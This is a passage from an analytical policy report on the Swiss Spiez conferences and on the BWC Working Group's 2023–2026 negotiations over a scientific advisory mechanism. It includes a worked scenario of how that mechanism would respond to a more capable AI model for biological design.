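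The fifth conference, in 2022, covered deep learning alongside synthetic biology. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, underlies most recent progress in AI. In their article that year, Brackmann and colleagues described AI as mature enough to influence many sciences and to help turn digital designs into physical things, such as artificial cells or new molecules. In about six years, the focus of the series had thus moved from how to interpret biological data to who might build what a computer designs. AI also made synthetic biology harder to treat as a separate topic, since scientists increasingly design DNA on a computer before they order or make it.

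### Evidence of influence on diplomats

The organisers have had good access to diplomats. On 23 November 2018, ten weeks after the third conference, Mogl and his colleague Beat Schmidt gave a "Science for Diplomats" briefing at the Chemical Weapons Convention's review conference in The Hague. They told delegates about cloud laboratories and machine learning while the subjects were still fairly new. A briefing like this reaches delegates much faster than a background paper produced every five years, but it is evidence only that the information was available to those who attended.

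Arias opened the 2022 conference with a speech (OPCW, 2022) in which he said the series continued discussions that had begun in the Scientific Advisory Board more than ten years earlier. He expected the talks to complement the board's work, which then included AI-assisted chemistry. Guests of honour are expected to praise their hosts, so his compliments are weak evidence that the conference was working on questions the OPCW cared about. The overlap in subjects is stronger evidence, but it does not show which body influenced the other, and the same Swiss experts have often served in both.

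Arias also gave an example of scientific advice influencing a decision. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention decided that using certain chemicals that act on the central nervous system as aerosols was inconsistent with law enforcement. He said the decision drew on extensive work by the Scientific Advisory Board. It also took years of diplomacy. Switzerland had first raised the issue in 2003, and after years of setbacks it succeeded through a vote it had called for with Australia and the United States, according to Spiez Laboratory. No comparable decision is known to have come from a Spiez conference.

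Switzerland has raised some of the same subjects in the BWC. Its paper on genome editing, for example, dates from 2018, when CRISPR was also on the programme at Spiez. The conferences probably helped the Swiss officials who prepared the technical papers of 2018 and 2019, since they could draw on recent discussions with leading researchers. But the papers give Switzerland's views, so they don't show that the conferences influenced other governments. That would require evidence that a state changed its position, laws or export controls because of something it learned at Spiez.

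People who attend the conferences may take ideas from them into other work. James Revill, a rapporteur in 2016, later led the UNIDIR study of possible review mechanisms for the BWC. Invernizzi was one of four vice-chairs at a meeting in Trieste in February 2024, where scientists from several regions tried out how an advisory body for the convention might work, with AI as the test topic. The InterAcademy Partnership's *BWC Scientific Advisory Body Proof of Concept* (2024) describes the meeting. Revill and Invernizzi both had expertise of their own, so their later roles do not prove that the conferences shaped the results.

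The clearest evidence that the conferences change minds concerns scientists. Brackmann and colleagues report that the question "What harm could your research do?" led many participants to rethink their work. The organisers are judging their own conference, but in one documented case, the drug-discovery company's scientists described the same change themselves. Brackmann and colleagues also found that bad intentions are often less of a problem than researchers' failure to notice that others could misuse their work, and a conference can help researchers notice this without having a mandate.

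## How the mechanism under negotiation compares with the Swiss design

At the end of 2022, the Ninth Review Conference gave advocates of a science body part of what they wanted. In paragraph 19 of its decisions, states undertook to develop, "with a view to establishing", a mechanism to review relevant science and advise states parties. They left the design to a new Working Group open to all of them. Paragraph 18 gave the group the parallel task of developing a mechanism for peaceful cooperation and assistance under Article X. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces both paragraphs and the group's rules. The group had fifteen days of substantive meetings a year, worked by consensus, and also had to consider verification and several other subjects.

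The group first met in March 2023. It moved towards a hybrid model instead of choosing between the rival designs of 2016. The Review Conference had hoped for a result before the end of 2025, but the seventh session closed that December with only about half of the draft report agreed, according to CBW Events. States added a session in February 2026 and met for the ninth time from 17 to 21 August.

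After the August session, the secretariat calculated that delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, either formally or in informal talks. That figure overstates how close they were to a deal. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates accept individual paragraphs on the assumption that they will later accept the whole report. If the report is not adopted, no state has to stand by the paragraphs it accepted.

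Some delegations used this to bargain. On 18 August the chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, asked Russia to confirm a sentence about a reserve list of up to ten replacement experts. Russia did not object to the list but withheld its confirmation until other states accepted a different paragraph of the report, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. Even a complete report would only be a recommendation, since the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027, has to make the decision.

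### The three bodies in the draft

The October 2025 draft set out the basic structure, which states amended during 2026. It has three parts:

- The **Review Group** is open to all. Each state party may name one expert, and the group meets for four days a year to discuss the assigned topics in general terms.
- The **Reporting Committee** has up to 25 experts, whom the Review Conference chooses from the states' nominees. It meets twice a year for three days and writes findings and recommendations.
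- **Temporary working groups** of up to 15 people each study one narrow question by a deadline. They may include specialists who belong to neither of the other bodies.

States parties' compulsory contributions would pay for the regular meetings and for the committee members' participation. Temporary groups could draw on both compulsory and voluntary contributions. The October draft also provided for three additional secretariat staff to support the mechanism.

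That draft made no similar provision for the travel of Review Group experts, though it would have let them take part online. In August 2026, however, states agreed that both standing bodies would meet in person in Geneva, with informal online meetings for the Reporting Committee. A poor country would therefore have a seat in the Review Group but might need a donor to pay for its expert's travel. At the August session, 33 experts from developing countries attended with money from the European Union and five governments.

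Some states wanted the mechanism to report annually, while others wanted the five-yearly Review Conference to consider any report. On 19 August, states agreed that the Review Group would report to states parties every year and that the Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation.

### Where the draft resembles the Swiss papers

| Feature | Swiss papers, 2015 and 2017 | Working Group draft |
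|---|---|---|
| Permanence | A standing arrangement | Standing bodies whose mandate each Review Conference must renew |
| Members | Technical experts from inside and outside government; no number or model in 2017 | One expert per state in the Review Group; up to 25 in the Reporting Committee |
| Setting | Apart from plenary debate | Separate expert bodies, meeting in closed session |
| Subjects | Possible misuse and new opportunities | Risks, benefits, governance, education and sharing of information |
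| Control of the agenda | Left open | Review Conference assigns topics; states parties may approve more |
| Results | Factual conclusions and recommendations based on science | Annual reports with findings and recommendations, and a five-year compilation |
| Money | Realistic resources; no sum | Compulsory contributions for regular meetings |

The draft contains most of what Switzerland asked for, but this is poor evidence of Swiss influence. Its hybrid design also draws on the Russian and American proposals of 2016.

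The closest model for the Reporting Committee is the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, which has the same number of seats, the same limit on consecutive terms and similar kinds of members. The OPCW also has a counterpart to the temporary working groups. But the BWC has no Director-General to appoint the experts and set up the groups, so the states would have to do both jointly.

The draft mechanism would be less permanent than the body Switzerland proposed in 2015. CBW Events reported that at the February session some delegates wanted the mechanism to continue until a Review Conference decided to end it, while others wanted it to require renewal at each conference. By August states had agreed that the conference would decide "on the renewal of its mandate", but they still disagreed about adding "by consensus". If a Review Conference ended in deadlock, as the one in 2016 did, the scientists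 might therefore lose their mandate even if almost every state valued their work.

### How the draft would handle an advance in AI

Meyer opened the August session by mentioning recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Suppose a company releases a much more capable AI model of this kind in April 2030, about two years before the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032.

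Someone first has to put the model on the agenda. In the version delegates discussed on 18 August, the Review Group takes up the topics the Review Conference has assigned and any others that states parties approve. If the 2027 conference had chosen AI as a topic, the experts could discuss the new model at their next meeting. Otherwise a government would have to persuade the other states parties to add it. The October 2025 draft let the annual Meeting of States Parties assign specific topics within a broad theme, but states have since disagreed about whether that meeting should have such powers.

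The calendar would add a further delay. Under the October draft, the Review Group normally meets within 90 days of the annual meeting, usually held in December, so its 2030 session would be over by April. The experts would first discuss the model in early 2031, the Reporting Committee would write its findings later that year, and governments would receive them around December, about twenty months after the release.

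Governments have 60 days to name their experts to the Review Group, after which it starts work. This deadline applies to appointments and not to new topics, so it would not delay this case. The appointments could still matter indirectly, because experts normally serve for three years. A government that had named a plant pathologist in 2029 might have nobody in the group who understood the model.

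A temporary working group could be quicker and bring in the relevant specialists. UNODA listed speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Shanghai AI Laboratory for a side event on frontier AI and biological risk during the August session. People like them could join a temporary group, but only if they were citizens of a state party.

Setting up a group would require every government's tacit consent. Under the October draft, the Reporting Committee would recommend a group, the chair would propose it to states, and it would go ahead if no state objected within a set period. Diplomats call this a silence procedure. States would approve the group's members by the same procedure, and the group could not start until it had enough money.

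According to the United Nations, states parties used the procedure in May 2021, when the pandemic had delayed meetings, to send several technical recommendations to later meetings for approval. That was a modest step, and a government that dislikes an inquiry into AI would have a stronger reason to object.

In February 2026 states disagreed about whether the annual meeting, as well as a Review Conference, should be able to create temporary groups. Some feared that waiting for a Review Conference would leave the mechanism unable to respond to events. Delegates also asked who would settle the finances if a group were created through the silence procedure. On 20 August delegates agreed on a paragraph under which temporary groups "may be established for a specific time". If the final text keeps the silence procedure, one objection in 2030 could return the decision to the slower annual cycle.

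The Reporting Committee would write the main findings, which would reach governments through the Review Group. Germany pointed out, about a similar proposal from Iran, that the committee meets after the Review Group, so its report might arrive too late for the group to consider that year. The draft's usual sequence of meetings would not solve this problem, but states could do so by meeting online or changing the calendar.

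The scientists could only advise, but each government could act on their report at home, for example by changing its export controls or its rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA. A collective response would need consensus at the 2032 Review Conference, unless states had by then allowed their annual meeting to take such decisions. The annual report would therefore be most useful to governments willing to act alone and to small countries that could not have analysed the model themselves.

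### Consensus and the powers of the annual meeting

At the start of the August session, Meyer set aside the disputes over the role of consensus in the new bodies and the role of the annual meeting because they were holding up everything else.

Under the October draft, the expert bodies adopt their reports by consensus but include any minority views. In February some delegations called for consensus reports, though many of them accepted that a report could set out experts' differing views. Others worried that detailed rules on reporting would hinder the experts. Meyer and others recognised that a scientific finding differs from a political decision.

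A report that all 25 experts accept would be harder for a government to dismiss. But if one member can block a sentence, the others may weaken it so that the report can go through. The right to record a minority view reduces this danger, as the OPCW board's rules show, provided no one can use the consensus rule to block the whole report. In August the words "by consensus" were still in brackets, the usual sign that states have not agreed. On the last day Russia treated one disputed paragraph as inseparable from the principle of consensus, while Germany asked to keep the words in brackets.

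The dispute over the annual meeting was sharpest on the reporting schedule. Russia cited Article XII, which assigns the review of new science to the Review Conference. Cuba also refused to name the annual meeting as the recipient of reports, and Iran wanted the committee's work to pass through the Review Group to the Review Conference. The United Kingdom replied that holding five annual reports for one conference "seriously undermines the value of that scientific advice". Panama compared the science mechanism with the cooperation mechanism, where nobody expected projects to wait five years for approval.

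The British and Panamanian argument is stronger on the practical question. Article XII does not stop governments from reading a report before a Review Conference. The compromise of 19 August gives governments annual reports but leaves open whether they may act on them together at their annual meeting. That question will come up again if a Review Conference cannot agree on the scientists' topics. In February delegates asked whether the mechanism should then stand idle for five years or the next annual meeting should try to settle the matter, as it did in 2017.

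### Who the experts are and whom they serve

States have long agreed that the experts should act as individuals, but governments would nominate them. Several delegations therefore wanted each expert to declare any conflicts of interest, such as shares in a biotechnology company. France said that without clear rules on independence, the experts might simply repeat national positions. Canada noted that scientists routinely make such declarations, and the United States added that a declared interest need not disqualify an expert, since the most experienced people often have one.

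Russia objected that national practices differ and that someone could use a groundless accusation to block an expert's work. It wanted governments to check for conflicts of interest when they chose their nominees. Cuba thought nobody could verify the statements. Meyer asked what would happen if an expert lied, and whether the scientist or the government would be to blame. Germany said that earlier versions had addressed the consequences but that states had deleted this language during the talks.

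France suggested collecting statements before the appointments, so that governments could reconsider a choice. The United Kingdom proposed that the chair of the relevant body review the membership of anyone who gave an incomplete or false statement, and India preferred a voluntary declaration. The French proposal best addresses Russia's concern, because a dispute before the appointment would not interrupt the experts' work. Switzerland had sought to protect the experts from political pressure by keeping them out of plenary debate, but this does not address financial interests or an employer's instructions.

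States also disagreed over geographical balance among the experts. Niger wanted the text to require "equitable geographical representation" and objected to a softer phrase that would have asked only for a good effort to achieve it. Many states supported Niger's position. Panama argued that Latin America, Africa and Europe have different vulnerabilities. Uganda, which has frequent disease outbreaks, said it would be shocked if experts discussed them without anyone from the affected region.

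Most of the states that spoke also wanted the phrase "gender balance", which they regarded as established UN language. Russia and Iran preferred a reference to equal opportunities for men and women. The United States wanted none of the disputed phrases and did not join the consensus on 18 August. Three days later Pakistan, which was leading the talks on science, presented a compromise on the paragraph to the full meeting. According to the United Nations transcript, Spain rejected the compromise's wording on gender, and Panama, Uganda, Cuba and Togo also wanted clearer language. A firm regional requirement could make it harder for a committee with only 25 seats to cover every scientific field, but a committee that most of the world regards as foreign would have trouble getting its advice accepted.

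There is little direct evidence on which arrangements work. The InterAcademy Partnership's 2024 trial run in Trieste suggests that scientists from different regions can at least attempt to study a fast-moving subject such as AI. But the academies organised that meeting themselves, so it could not test whether governments would accept the experts chosen or let them study an awkward question.

The International Science Council (Forman et al., 2025) recommended a dedicated body to assess new science systematically and give continuous, independent advice. It also called for defined functions and for horizon scanning, the regular search for early signs of change. The draft includes monitoring among the mechanism's tasks, but six days of formal committee meetings a year leave little time for it, so much of the work would fall to the new staff and to online meetings.

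### The price of agreement on cooperation

The science mechanism also depends on the negotiation over the Article X mechanism, which has little to do with scientific advice. Many developing countries want the convention to give them better access to equipment, training and technology, and the Article X mechanism is meant to provide it. Under the October draft, a Steering Group of 20 states would select projects, a larger Advisory Group of all states parties would approve them as a package, and a voluntary fund would pay for them.

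Negotiators have kept the two mechanisms parallel, even reordering paragraphs in August so that the decisions to create them would match. However, CBW Events noted in 2025 that members of the Steering Group would represent their governments, whereas the Reporting Committee would consist of independent experts.

The funding also differs. Compulsory contributions would cover the scientists' regular meetings, but cooperation projects would depend on donors. India recalled that the cooperation fund had also started out with compulsory contributions, but states made it voluntary while seeking consensus. In August the United States opposed accepting money from donors that are not states parties. The Netherlands wanted the European Union to be able to contribute, and warned that it was unlikely to contribute itself if the EU could not. Countries that care most about Article X could reasonably see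 this as an unequal bargain, because scientific advice would have a guaranteed budget while they would get only a promise of projects.

Trade restrictions are even harder to agree on, because some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological equipment, while exporting countries insist on their right to refuse a sale that might contribute to a weapon. On 21 August states agreed on part of a text recalling what earlier Review Conferences said about such restrictions, but other parts remained open. Because the whole report needs consensus, a dispute over export licences could prevent the creation of a scientific committee whose design nearly everyone accepts.

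This has led some individual delegates to ask whether another forum would serve better. CBW Events mentions the 1925 Geneva Protocol as one possibility. Scientific advice could support investigations of alleged use under the protocol, and it would not have to be balanced against an equivalent of Article X, which the protocol lacks. But the protocol covers only use, so a body attached to it would have weaker grounds for examining the development and production of weapons, which new techniques often affect first.

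Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who had presided over the 2022 Review Conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic about a deal but that without one "the whole process risks imploding". The tenth session, the last under the group's mandate, opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out that the convention still lacked a permanent body to assess new science (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The outcome of the session was pending, as was that of the Meeting of States Parties due on 14–16 December, which was to set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference.
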